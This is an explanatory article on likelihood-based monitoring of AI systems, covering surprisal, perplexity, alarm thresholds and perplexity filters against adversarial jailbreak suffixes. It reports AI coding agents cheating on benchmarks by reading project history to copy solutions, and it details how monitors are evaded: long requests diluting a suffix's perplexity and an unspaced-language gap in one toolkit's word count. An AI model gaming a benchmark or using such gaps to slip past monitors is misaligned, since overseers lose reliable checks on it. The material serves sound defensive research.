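# Surprise and error in likelihood-based monitoring of AI systems

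## What does it mean for a model to be surprised, and how do monitors use it?

Likelihood-based monitoring oversees artificial intelligence systems by measuring how improbable their inputs, outputs or internal states are. The monitor gives each case a score and raises an alarm when the score is high. A case may be a user's question to a chatbot, the chatbot's answer, or a command run by an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks with software tools). Engineers use these monitors to detect attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help, as well as the model's own mistakes and misconduct.

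"Surprise" is a technical term here. A word surprises a model if the model gave it a low probability of coming next, and the term does not imply a feeling. A word's probability alone is not enough to determine whether it is false or harmful.

### From next-token probabilities to perplexity

A large language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results are positive and add up to one. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15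 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

A chatbot writes by drawing a token from such a distribution, adding it to the text and repeating the process. A monitor puts the same numbers to another use. It takes a text that already exists and looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that in fact came next. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of that probability:

surprisal(wᵢ) = −log₂ p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

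Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0 bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. Researchers who study human reading use the same quantity, because people tend to spend longer on words with high surprisal. In *Language models emulate certain cognitive profiles*, Haller, Bolliger and Jaeger (2024) define surprisal over the true distribution of words in context, but they note that nobody has access to that distribution and use a language model's estimate instead. Surprisal therefore depends on both the text and the model, so the same line of Python may have low surprisal under one model and high surprisal under another.

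To score a whole text one could multiply the token probabilities, but the product shrinks with every token added, and a long, dull letter would come out less probable than a short burst of gibberish. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging first. It is the exponential of the average surprisal per token:

perplexity = 2^[(surprisal(w₁) + … + surprisal(wₙ)) / n]

A perplexity of 17 means that the tokens in a text were, on average, as hard to predict as a pick among 17 equally likely tokens. Many papers compute perplexity with natural logarithms and powers of e, but the choice of base doesn't change the result.

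A single rare name can raise a text's perplexity sharply. For example, a text of four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.001 has surprisals of 1, 2, 3.3 and 10 bits. The average is about 4.1 bits, which gives a perplexity of about 17. The last token might be an uncommon surname. Replacing it with a word of probability 0.5 would lower the perplexity to about 3.6.

The name has this effect because the text is short. Among 99 other tokens averaging 1.8 bits each, the same name would raise the perplexity only from about 3.6 to 3.8. Averaging can therefore also hide something that ought to stand out. *Trajectory Guard* (2026), a paper on an anomaly detector for AI agents, reports this problem with a different kind of score. The detector at first averaged numerical representations of all the steps in an agent's run, which hid the odd step and made bad runs indistinguishable from valid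 ones. Some perplexity filters avoid this problem by scoring a prompt in short windows.

The n in the formula also depends on the model, because models split text into tokens differently. Jurafsky and Martin caution that perplexities from models with different tokenisers are hard to compare, so an alarm level chosen for one scoring model cannot simply be reused for another.

Entropy is the surprisal a model expects, on average, for the next token, before that token is known:

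entropy = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w), summed over every token w in the vocabulary

The entropy, or expected surprisal, of the textbook's four-word distribution is about 1.75 bits. If "all" comes next, its surprisal of 1.2 bits is below the entropy; if "that" comes next, its surprisal of 3.6 bits is almost 2 bits above it. Excess surprisal, which is surprisal minus entropy, distinguishes cases that perplexity does not. Where a sentence calls for one of 1,024 equally likely names, the entropy is 10 bits and every name has a surprisal of 10 bits, so the excess is zero. A 10-bit token after "two plus two equals" would have an excess close to 10 bits, because the entropy there should be near zero.

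### What gets scored, and by which model

The simplest text to monitor is the user's prompt. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) looks for adversarial suffixes, machine-optimised strings that an attacker adds to a request so that a model complies where it would otherwise refuse. The strings look like gibberish, so they have high perplexity. Alon and Kamfonas computed perplexity with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, rather than with the chatbot under attack. *SALLIE* (2026), which presents a detector of attacks in text and images, still used the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 for its comparison perplexity filter. A small scorer needs little compute and works even when the protected model's probabilities are secret. But its surprise depends on the web pages on which OpenAI trained GPT-2, and those may be a poor guide to what people now ask a chatbot.

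The model that wrote an answer usually also scores it, because it computes the probabilities as it writes. The aim is to catch hallucinations, meaning fluent statements that are false or that the source material does not support. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) sorts detection methods by what they examine. Some, including perplexity, use token probabilities. Others sample several answers and check whether they agree, inspect the model's internal states, or ask the model to grade itself. Methods based on token probabilities require access to those probabilities, and some commercial providers return only the text.

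Monitoring an agent's actions requires a different notion of probability, one that applies to steps such as "delete the test file", because the exact wording of the command hardly matters. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) used a language model to summarise each action, placed the summaries as points on a two-dimensional map, and estimated how densely each group of agents populated each region. Their tool highlights regions that one group visits more than the others do. Unlike a plain rarity score, it does not single out actions that are rare in every group.

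Finally, a monitor can score the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes between input and output. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to use such internal evidence to detect when a model produced an output in an unusual way. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), the defender has a trusted set of examples on which the model is known to behave normally, and tests whether a new output draws on the same internal mechanisms as those examples. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many combinations of internal features and scoring rules. Some separated normal from anomalous outputs well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks.

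### The hope: cheap detection of harms nobody has labelled

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) presents anomaly detection as a way to warn human operators about hazards and catch novel misuses. The detector it describes can trigger a fail-safe policy and flag the case for a person. A score for unfamiliarity can help catch novel misuses because it needs only normal cases, whereas a classifier trained on past attacks needs labelled examples of them and a reviewer with a checklist looks for what is on the list.

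Likelihood-based monitoring is also attractive because it needs few resources. Scoring a prompt takes one pass through a small model. For scoring answers, Kang and colleagues note that methods using a single output are computationally efficient, and that unsupervised methods need no labels or extra training, though they may be less accurate than a detector trained for the task.

Zhong and colleagues describe a case in which this hope was fulfilled. Agents on a coding benchmark were using a command that displays a project's history to find the correct solution and copy it. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model acting as judge, classified this as a routine investigation step and identified the problem only after the researchers gave it a report of the issue. On *Hodoscope*'s map, the same behaviour appeared as a cluster peculiar to one model. The researchers also used the tool to find an unreported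 exploit of the same kind on another benchmark, Commit0. After the maintainers removed the history, the model MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

This success depended on people reading what was in the cluster. Zhong and colleagues say that many distinctive patterns are legitimate differences in strategy, and they leave it to a reviewer to judge each one. A filter that blocks every prompt above a certain perplexity has no reviewer, so it relies on the score alone.

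### From a score to an alarm

A monitor raises an alarm when a score exceeds its threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to choose one. The operator collects legitimate prompts, scores them, and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of them, say 5%, exceeds it. That share is the intended false-positive rate, the proportion of legitimate cases that raise an alarm. This method needs no bad examples, which suits monitors meant to catch unlabelled harms, but it doesn't show the operator the detection rate, the proportion of bad cases that raise an alarm.

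The false-positive rate can also exceed the intended 5% when legitimate prompts differ from those used to set the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds on 200 tidy, curated instructions, then applied them to harmless prompts from real chatbot users. For one detector, which reads internal representations, the false-positive rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model it protected. For a windowed perplexity filter, it was between 12.2% and 17.4%.

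The false-alarm rate also depends on what the operator counts as one case, because a monitor may have many chances to raise an alarm during a single agent task. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) calculates that with a false-positive rate of 5% at each of ten independent opportunities, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless task is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"). This is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, bad cases tend to score lower than good ones. For example, one detector that Tehabsim and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.09 on a family of suffix attacks against the model Llama-3,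 which means the attacks nearly always scored lower than the honest prompts.

A monitor with a high AUROC can still be useless as an alarm. Gao monitored an agent for signs that it would obey malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. The monitor's AUROC over individual runs was 0.922, yet at the threshold set for 5% false alarms per task, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. The sample is small (Gao had set 40 such cases as the minimum for a firm conclusion), but the two results are compatible. AUROC averages over every pairing of a good case with a bad one, whereas a strict threshold depends on the few highest-scoring good cases. If every bad case scored above 92% of the good ones and below the remaining 8%, the AUROC would be 0.92, but a threshold allowing 5% false alarms would detect no bad cases.

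None of these measures accounts for the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are bad. Alon and Kamfonas assembled 1,486 attack prompts and nearly 175,000 ordinary ones, a base rate below 1%. A filter with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 1,750 of those ordinary prompts, more than the total number of attacks.

A deception probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations from examples labelled deceptive or honest. Its output is not a likelihood score, because a high value means that new activations resemble those from the deceptive examples, however probable the text is. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, built theirs by replaying agents' transcripts through an open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and fitting a logistic regression to its internal states. Operators use such a probe much as they use a perplexity filter, setting a threshold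 on familiar data and treating anything above it as evidence of wrongdoing. A probe's threshold can be just as unreliable on unfamiliar data as a perplexity filter's. Tehabsim and colleagues also tested a probe that they had trained to recognise harmful prompts. With a threshold set for 5% false alarms on the curated instructions, it flagged between 12.4% and 19.8% of real users' harmless prompts.

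## Why is an improbable output not thereby a wrong one?

A monitor that raises an alarm at improbable text relies on an inference. If the text were legitimate, its probability would probably not be this low. It is this low, so the text is probably not legitimate. This looks like *modus tollens*, the deductive rule that "if X then Y" and "not Y" together prove "not X". In *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning*, the philosopher Sober argues that the rule has no counterpart for probabilities.

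Sober's counterexample is a card drawn at random from a normal deck. The chance of drawing the seven of hearts is 1/52, yet drawing it is no reason to doubt that the deck is normal. The other 51 cards were equally improbable, so anyone who doubted the deck because the card was improbable would have to doubt it whatever card came up.

With enough data, good theories give the observed results a probability below any fixed floor, even one far lower than 1/52. Sober quotes the biologist Richard Dawkins, who proposed rejecting any theory of the origin of life that gave life on Earth a probability below one in 100 billion billion, roughly the number of planets in the universe. That floor is a surprisal of about 66 bits, and a correct theory of a roulette wheel can fall far below it. Suppose the theory gives double zero a probability of 1/38 on each spin, and 3,800 spins produce 100 double zeros,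 exactly the expected number. The probability of that precise series of results is (1/38)¹⁰⁰ × (37/38)³⁷⁰⁰, a surprisal of about 667 bits. The wheel did what the theory predicts, but the probability is tiny because, like that of a long text, it is a product of thousands of numbers below one.

Sober grants one exception. If a hypothesis gives an observation a probability of zero, the observation refutes it. This exception never applies to a language model's own probabilities, because they are all above zero.

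### Rare outcomes and surprising ones

In 1948 the mathematician Warren Weaver proposed a "surprise index" to separate the surprising from the merely rare. Cook, in *A surprising result about surprise index*, gives the formula for an outcome i with probability pᵢ:

Sᵢ = (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …) / pᵢ

The numerator is the average of the outcomes' probabilities, with each pⱼ weighted by itself because outcome j occurs with probability pⱼ. If all outcomes are equally likely, each has an index of 1, however many there are. Cook's contrasting example is the number of legs of a randomly chosen person. The index is about 1 for two legs and large for any other number, because a far more probable outcome was possible.

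Philosophers have since asked what, besides improbability, makes a fact surprising. In *What Makes Something Surprising?*, Baras and Na'aman start from the exact number of specks of dust on a desk, which should surprise nobody even though nobody expects it. They review several earlier proposals, including Paul Horwich's view that surprising facts cast doubt on our beliefs about the circumstances. Another, George Schlesinger's, requires an event to be improbable as a kind as well as in its details, which would exclude the seven of hearts if the relevant kind is "some ordinary card". On their own view, a fact merits surprise when it is both unexpected and significant to the person, whether the significance is evidential, moral, personal or aesthetic.

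In *Seeing Patterns in Randomness*, Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018) compare two results of flipping a coin 30 times: a jumble of ones and zeros, and 30 zeros. Both have a probability of 2⁻³⁰. But "print thirty zeros" describes the second string completely, while the shortest description of the jumble is the jumble itself. They define surprise as the (normalised) gap between the length of an outcome's encoding under the assumed random process and the length of its shortest description. A large gap suggests that some other process produced the outcome. When the Bulgarian national lottery drew the same six numbers twice running in 2009, a commission investigated, although the repeated set was as probable as any other.

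A surprisal score includes none of these additional factors. Both strings score 30 bits, though only one would lead anybody to inspect the coin. A striking pattern does not prove that something is wrong, either. Maguire and colleagues mention a cloud shaped like a dog, which catches the eye but, on reflection, changes nobody's beliefs about clouds.

### Evidence needs a rival hypothesis

Sober also considers whether an improbable observation must at least count against a hypothesis, even if it does not make the hypothesis improbable. An example from the statistician Richard Royall shows that it need not. A valet fetches one of his employer's two urns. In one urn 2% of the balls are white, and in the other 0.0001% are. The employer draws a white ball. This draw had only a 2% chance if the valet brought the 2% urn, but it is strong evidence that he did, because a white ball is 20,000 times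 more probable from that urn than from the other.

The general principle is the law of likelihood, which the philosopher Ian Hacking formulated in 1965. An observation E favours hypothesis H₁ over hypothesis H₂ if and only if

P(E | H₁) > P(E | H₂)

The likelihood ratio, the ratio of the two probabilities, is a common measure of the strength of the evidence. It depends only on their relative size, however small both are. Suppose an honest AI agent runs a certain diagnostic command in one task in 1,000. If hijacked agents run it in one task in ten, the command favours hijacking by a factor of 100. If hijacked agents run it in only one task in 100,000, because they have no use for diagnostics, it favours honesty by a factor of 100. The command's surprisal under normal operation is about 10 bits in both cases.

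Mayo (2018), in *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence*, discusses a medical example of Royall's in which whether the data favour a hypothesis depends on the alternative it is compared with. An old treatment works in about 20% of patients, and a new one works in 9 patients out of 17. If the new treatment were no better than the old, the probability of a result at least this good would be about 0.003. The data favour a success rate of 50% over one of 20% by a factor of about 89, and a rate of 80% over one of 20% by a factor of only 4. But they favour the 20% rate over a rate of 90% by a factor of 22.

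Mayo does not think this discredits the ordinary significance test, which measures how improbable such a large departure would be if the new treatment were no better. In Mayo's view, the test supports the conclusion that the success rate is somewhat above 20%, but should not be taken as support for 90%. Sober is more critical of the test. R. A. Fisher, who developed significance testing, wrote that after an improbable result, either a rare chance has occurred or the theory is false. Sober agrees, but denies that this is evidence against the theory.

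### The rival that always fits

The statistician George Barnard pointed out a weakness in the law of likelihood in a 1972 review of Hacking's book. Whatever the data, one can propose the hypothesis that "things just had to turn out the way they actually did", which gives the data a probability of 1. Under the law, any sequence of 100 tosses of a fair coin supports this hypothesis over the hypothesis that the coin is fair by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

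If a model gives a text probability p, Barnard's rival hypothesis, that this exact text was inevitable, gives it probability 1. The likelihood ratio in favor of the rival is 1/p, and the logarithm of that ratio, log₂(1/p), is the text's surprisal. Treating raw surprisal as evidence of wrongdoing therefore amounts to comparing normal operation with a hypothesis that nobody held before seeing the text.

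Royall accepted that if the top card of a shuffled deck is the ace of diamonds, the evidence favours the hypothesis that all 52 cards are aces of diamonds over the hypothesis of a normal deck by a factor of 52. He defended this by distinguishing evidence from belief, arguing that trick decks are so rare that a factor of 52 should convince nobody. But the evidence no longer favours a trick deck if the sceptic has to state the rival hypothesis before the draw. The hypothesis "this deck consists of 52 copies of some card" covers 52 possible trick decks. If they are equally likely, the chance of drawing the ace of diamonds is 1/52, the same as from a normal deck, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

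Some rival hypotheses keep their advantage even when stated before the outcome is known. Before the first flip, anyone might consider that a coin could have two heads. A commenter on *Another Non-Anthropic Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that nobody is certain a coin is fair, so 50 heads in a row should make us suspect a biased coin. Even if only one coin in a million is two-headed, 50 heads make the odds about a billion to one that this coin is. A jumbled sequence of 50 flips is just as improbable if the coin is fair, but no rival hypothesis that anyone had in mind makes it more probable.

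For a monitor, this means someone has to specify the suspected fault in advance, well enough to estimate which outputs it would make more probable. One usable rival hypothesis is that an attacker's optimisation program wrote part of the prompt, since such programs tend to produce gibberish. The hypothesis that "something is wrong" is too vague to give any output a definite probability.

Mayo argues that even a rival hypothesis stated in advance is not enough. The blog post *Breaking the Law! (of likelihood)* quotes Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who wrote in 1930 that one cannot tell a large likelihood ratio from a small one without knowing how often such values arise when the tested hypothesis is true. Hacking had given up his own law of likelihood by 1972 because he doubted that the same ratio meant the same degree of support in different problems. Operators meet Neyman and Pearson's requirement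 when they use legitimate cases to set a threshold, but the threshold doesn't determine which departures from normality are bad. For example, many tails in a run of coin tosses count against fairness if the suspected fault is a bias towards tails, but in favour of fairness if the suspected bias is towards heads.

There is a good argument for using surprise to decide which outputs to inspect, even without a rival hypothesis to explain them. Maguire and colleagues criticise Pierre Baldi and Laurent Itti's theory of surprise, which measures how far an observation shifts belief among hypotheses already under consideration. A brick through the window is surprising precisely because nobody was considering it. People notice that something is odd before they can explain it, and engineers want a monitor for unforeseen harms to flag odd outputs in the same way. Whether an odd output is evidence of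 a fault still depends on what explanation the person inspecting it can find.

### Every long text is improbable

Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, so each head has a surprisal of 0.15 bits and each tail 3.32 bits. In 100 flips, the most likely single sequence is all heads, with a total surprisal of 15.2 bits. A sequence with ten tails, the expected number, has a surprisal of 46.9 bits, which is also the entropy of the 100 flips. Any particular sequence with ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable than all heads. But there are about 17 trillion such sequences and only one with no tails, so exactly ten tails come up in 13% of runs, and all heads in about one run in 38,000.

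Suppose a monitor checks a coin that should land heads 90% of the time, and raises an alarm when a run of 100 flips scores more than 40 bits of surprise. The likeliest run, all heads, scores 15.2 bits. Eight tails are enough to exceed 40, and 79% of runs from a working coin have at least eight. MacKay (2003), in *The Source Coding Theorem*, prints 15 random samples from an equivalent source of zeros and ones, and 12 of them exceed 40 bits. Raising the threshold to 65 bits would cut the false-positive rate to about 4%, but the monitor would still miss a broken coin that only lands heads, since its runs would score 15.2 bits. Some detectors therefore test for typicality, flagging scores that are too low as well as those that are too high.

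Weaver's index does not help with whole sequences. For a run with exactly ten tails it is about 316,000, even though ten is the expected number. The average probability in its numerator comes mostly from sequences with very few tails, which are individually more probable than this run but seldom occur, even as a group. Averaging surprisals instead of probabilities removes the problem, because the run's surprisal equals the average surprisal, or entropy, so its excess surprisal is zero.

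Information theorists call the sequences whose surprisal per symbol is close to the entropy the *typical set*. As sequences get longer, nearly all of the probability falls within this set, though each member is improbable. The textbook proof assumes independent symbols, which words in a text are not, but Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) extended the result to real language models in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*. Because entropy is the expected surprisal, each new token's excess surprisal (its surprisal minus the entropy) has an expected value of zero, whatever came before it. If the surprisals are bounded, the average excess approaches zero over many tokens, so the text's average surprisal approaches its average entropy.

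Mudireddy and colleagues generated long texts with GPT-2 and Meta's more recent Llama 3.1 8B. Average surprisal stayed within two standard deviations of average entropy, even though very long generated texts could be repetitive, ungrammatical and generally poor. They then used Llama to score texts from elsewhere. An article from *Harper's Magazine* and a text by OpenAI's o1 Pro both had surprisal several standard deviations above the entropy. An excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland* was several standard deviations below it, because Llama had memorised the excerpt and gave each next token a probability of about 99% on average. In these trials the score depended on whether the model had generated the text or seen it in training. A monitor that treated high surprisal as an error would have flagged the *Harper's* article and passed the repetitive generated text.

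They also prove that the typical set is a vanishing fraction of all grammatically correct strings of a given length, and that nearly all the other strings are more surprising than typical ones. The proof assumes only that the model stays some way short of treating all grammatical strings as equally likely. It counts possible strings regardless of how often people write them, so it does not show that most human writing would look improbable. It does show that there are far more grammatically correct texts than a model is likely to produce.

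Length also affects monitors that look at single tokens. Suppose that at each token, whatever came before, there is a 0.1% chance of some rare event, such as the model drawing an unusual synonym from the improbable end of its distribution. The chance of at least one such event in a flawless answer of 1,000 tokens is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If an improbable event has a one-in-1,000 chance of occurring at each token, the chance that it occurs at least once is about 10% in an answer of 100 tokens and over 99% in one of 5,000. A monitor that flagged every such event would flag most long answers and few short ones, even if they were equally good. To keep false alarms at 5% for answers of 1,000 tokens, it would have to flag only events rarer than about one in 20,000 per token. A threshold that strict would miss any mistake whose wording is only moderately improbable.

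### When errors really are less probable

Surprise scores can help detect errors even though an improbable output is not necessarily wrong, provided that errors have high scores more often than correct outputs do. By the law of likelihood, an alarm is then evidence of error, and its strength is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. If a monitor detects 60% of errors and flags 5% of correct answers, an alarm favours error by a factor of 12, although the share of alarms that are true also depends on the base rate of errors. If the detection rate is below the false-positive rate, an alarm is evidence that the output is correct. Which rate is higher is an empirical question, and the answer can differ with the scoring model, the type of error and the kind of text.

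Grammar is a favourable case for treating improbable outputs as errors, because grammatical errors are fairly clear and language models learn from mostly grammatical text. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) treats a sentence's probability as depending on both how likely anyone is to express its message and whether its wording follows the rules. "Cordelia went to the store" is less probable than "He went to the store" because few people are called Cordelia, but both are grammatical. GPT-2 even assigns a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

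Hu and colleagues tested this account on 280,000 pairs of English and Chinese sentences. When they compared a grammatical English sentence with an ungrammatical version of nearly the same message, the models gave the grammatical one the higher probability about 80% of the time. When they pooled the English sentences and tried to separate good from bad by score alone, the AUROC never exceeded 0.75. This held for both GPT-2 and the far larger Llama-3-70B, and for all five scores they tried, including ones that corrected for sentence length and word frequency. They also point out that no threshold on uncorrected probability could work perfectly, because grammatical sentences can be arbitrarily long, so infinitely many are less probable than any given ungrammatical one.

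The defenders' claim is therefore true of grammar when the message is held fixed, but much weaker when the message varies. Monitoring usually falls under the second case, because a monitor has to score a single answer without a corrected version to compare it with.

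## What do perplexity filters catch, and which honest prompts do they block?

Perplexity filters are meant to catch adversarial suffixes, which are far stranger than a grammatical error. The program that searches for a suffix selects strings for their effect on the target model, regardless of readability. The result tends to be word fragments, stray punctuation and scraps of code in an order no writer would produce, and a language model gives most of these tokens a very low probability. An alarm is good evidence of an adversarial suffix only if people with legitimate requests seldom type equally improbable text.

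Perplexity filters have two common designs. A whole-prompt filter computes one perplexity for the entire prompt, while a windowed filter computes one for each short run of tokens and flags the prompt if any run's perplexity exceeds the threshold.

### The original experiment

Alon and Kamfonas used GCG, a published attack program, to produce 1,407 prompts from 67 harmful requests. They added 79 jailbreaks that people had written to get GPT-4 to give help it would normally refuse. Two-thirds of their nearly 175,000 legitimate prompts were instructions from one training dataset. The rest included reading-comprehension questions, 10,000 prompts about Python code and 6,994 messages from people's conversations with GPT-4.

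Under GPT-2, nearly 90% of the machine-generated attacks had a perplexity above 1,000, and all were above 200. These figures exclude prompts that ended in a placeholder of 20 exclamation marks, which the researchers did not count as real attacks. Those prompts had perplexities below 18 because, after the first few exclamation marks, another is easy to predict, even though the string is meaningless.

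Most legitimate prompts in good English had low perplexity, but some legitimate prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks. Many of these were single words or short phrases from the middle of a conversation, especially ones containing non-English tokens, mathematical expressions, program code, misspellings or unusual symbols. A short reply is often predictable to someone who has read the question, but the filter scored each message without the rest of the conversation. For 33 different one-word messages, including "Yes", "Continue" and "389", the filter could not calculate a score, because a one-token message has no earlier text for the model to predict from.

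To compare filters, Alon and Kamfonas used the F2 score. It combines recall, which is the detection rate, with precision, the share of alarms that are true, and gives recall more weight:

F2 = (5 × precision × recall) / (4 × precision + recall)

If a filter detected 90% of attacks and 77% of its alarms were true, its F2 score would be about 87%. On the test set, a perplexity threshold of 1,000, almost exactly the best value found, scored 87.2%. Lowering the threshold to 400 reduced the score to 83.3%. A lower threshold cannot reduce the number of attacks detected, so the drop must have come from additional false alarms.

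A classifier that used both perplexity and the number of tokens did better, at 94.2%. Length helps because a suffix attack adds a long suffix to a full request, while many legitimate prompts with extremely high perplexity were very short. The classifier detected 355 of the 359 machine-generated attacks in the test set but missed all 23 human-written ones. Excluding those 23 raised its score to 99.1%.

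A different threshold would not have separated the handwritten jailbreaks from ordinary prompts, because attacks written in fluent language have perplexities similar to those of ordinary text. *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, a blog post that reproduced the experiment, shows most of the 79 handwritten jailbreaks with perplexities between 20 and 60, and a few up to about 150. Most of the ordinary reading-comprehension prompts lie between 10 and 90.

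The 94.2% also depends on the mix of prompts. Alon and Kamfonas drew their test prompts from the same collections as their training prompts, and they say that data closer to real use would be better. In those collections, the strangest legitimate prompts tended to be short, so a user who pastes several hundred tokens of unusual code or notation does not fit the pattern the classifier learned.

### How a long request hides a suffix

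When Alon and Kamfonas plotted perplexity against length, the attacks formed a sloping band, with shorter prompts scoring higher. The later reproduction found the same band and traced it to the way perplexity averages over tokens. If the request has little influence on how predictable the suffix is, the logarithm of the whole prompt's perplexity is an average of the two parts, weighted by their lengths:

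log P = (n₁ log P₁ + n₂ log P₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ and P₁ are the length and perplexity of the request, and n₂ and P₂ are those of the suffix. In the post's simulated attacks, the average request was 14.5 tokens at perplexity 10, and the average suffix was 28 tokens at perplexity 25,000. The simulated points fell almost exactly on the real ones, although the post calls the assumption behind the formula a big one.

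The request averages 3.3 bits per token and the suffix 14.6. Together the 42.5 tokens average about 10.8 bits, which gives a perplexity of about 1,700, well above a threshold of 1,000. If the request is 500 tokens long, the same suffix makes up only a twentieth of the prompt, so the average falls to 3.9 bits and the perplexity to about 15, lower than that of many harmless questions. With this suffix, the perplexity drops below 1,000 once the request is longer than about 20 tokens, the length of an ordinary sentence.

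The same dilution occurred in real prompts. The reproduction included attacks of up to almost 2,000 tokens, and as the length approached 1,000 tokens, prompts with a suffix became hard to distinguish from the same prompts without one.

### Scoring in windows

Windows remove most of this problem. If a filter divides a prompt into runs of ten tokens, a 28-token suffix always fills at least one run completely, and that run has a perplexity of around 25,000 however long the request is. (Watching for a jump in excess surprisal is another way to locate the suffix.)

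Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested whole-prompt and ten-token-window filters with five chatbots, most with about seven billion parameters. They set each threshold at the highest score of any prompt in a standard collection of harmful requests without suffixes, so every request in that collection passed by design. The filters were meant to detect only the suffixes, and handling the requests themselves depended on the chatbot's training. Both filters detected nearly every suffix attack.

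The filters also rejected many ordinary instructions. On AlpacaEval, a set of prompts for testing how well chatbots follow instructions, the whole-prompt filter rejected 6.3% on average and the windowed filter 8.9%. Alon and Kamfonas summarise this as roughly 7%, while Jain and colleagues write of about one prompt in ten and call that rate untenable for a filter that discards what it flags. The rate depended heavily on the scoring model. The whole-prompt filter rejected 2.7% of the instructions with Falcon and 11.1% with Vicuna, using the same instructions and the same rule for setting the threshold.

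Each additional window gives an honest prompt another chance to exceed the threshold. With Guanaco as the scoring model, checking windows instead of whole prompts raised the rejection rate from 5.7% to 16.2%. But with two of the five models, windows produced slightly fewer false alarms, perhaps because the threshold rose as well.

False alarms can be much rarer when the legitimate text is uniform. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report from Google, covers attacks that hide instructions for an AI assistant in an email it will read. The researchers ran the filter on only the email, the part an attacker could control. The filter detected 75% of attacks that used unreadable strings against Gemini 1.5 Flash, with no false alarms, and 68% of those against Gemini 1.5 Pro, with 1% false alarms. It detected 90% of strings that an attacker had developed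 against a different model, with about 0.6% false alarms. Windows of 20 tokens worked best. The filter performed poorly against readable attacks. The researchers also warn that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so one threshold and window size may not suit every topic.

### A filter in a public toolkit

NVIDIA includes a perplexity filter in NeMo Guardrails, a software library for adding safety checks to chatbots. According to NVIDIA's documentation page *Jailbreak Protection*, the filter uses GPT-2-large to compute the perplexity of the beginning and the end of an input, and flags the input if either exceeds 1,845.65. At that threshold, it detected 49 of 50 GCG attacks and flagged 0.04% of legitimate prompts.

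Together, the two rates would make an alarm about 2,450 times more probable for such an attack than for a legitimate prompt. But NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest score among those same 50 attacks, so the 49 detections follow from that choice and do not predict how many new suffixes the filter would detect. The false-positive rate is more informative, though it was measured only on the legitimate prompts in three datasets used in jailbreak research and 1,000 ordinary instructions.

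The filter examines only inputs of more than 20 words, which excludes the one-word replies and short phrases that had high scores in Alon and Kamfonas's data. But it counts any string between spaces as a word. Chinese and Japanese do not put spaces between words, so a long prompt in either language may count as only a few words and go unchecked.

The library's second check works in almost the opposite way, treating long, highly predictable text as suspicious. It divides the length of the input by its perplexity and raises an alarm if the result exceeds 89.79. An input of length 2,700 with a perplexity of 30 would score 90 and trigger it. The check suits handwritten jailbreaks, which are often long and fluent, but its alarms are much weaker evidence than those of the first check. On NVIDIA's data it detected 31.19% of jailbreaks and flagged 7.44% of legitimate prompts, so an alarm raises the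 odds of a jailbreak only about fourfold. Some of its false alarms were mislabelled jailbreaks, and a substantial number resembled the instructions that developers write to configure a chatbot.

NVIDIA warns that the current version of both checks is for English only and will produce significantly more false alarms on other languages and on code.

### Code, languages and dialects

The warnings about code and mathematics come from inspecting high-scoring prompts. Neither Alon and Kamfonas nor NVIDIA reports a false-positive rate for code or mathematics alone. There is more evidence about language and dialect, and it partly contradicts the usual warning.

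In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) used models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families to measure the perplexity of different versions of the same English passages. A rule-based program rewrote the standard American English text in five other varieties of English, and Google Translate translated it into six other languages. Yang also damaged some copies at random, for instance by inserting stray characters. The table gives each version's perplexity per token divided by the original's.

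| Version of the passage | Perplexity relative to standard American English |
|---|---|
| Singapore English | 4.9 |
| Random characters inserted, at a rate of 5% | 4.4 |
| Indian English | 4.0 |
| African American English | 3.1 |
| Appalachian English | 2.1 |
| Chicano English | 1.5 |
| Yoruba | 1.4 |
| Chinese | 1.3 |
| Polish | 0.7 |
| French | 0.6 |
| Hindi | 0.4 |
| Khmer | 0.2 |

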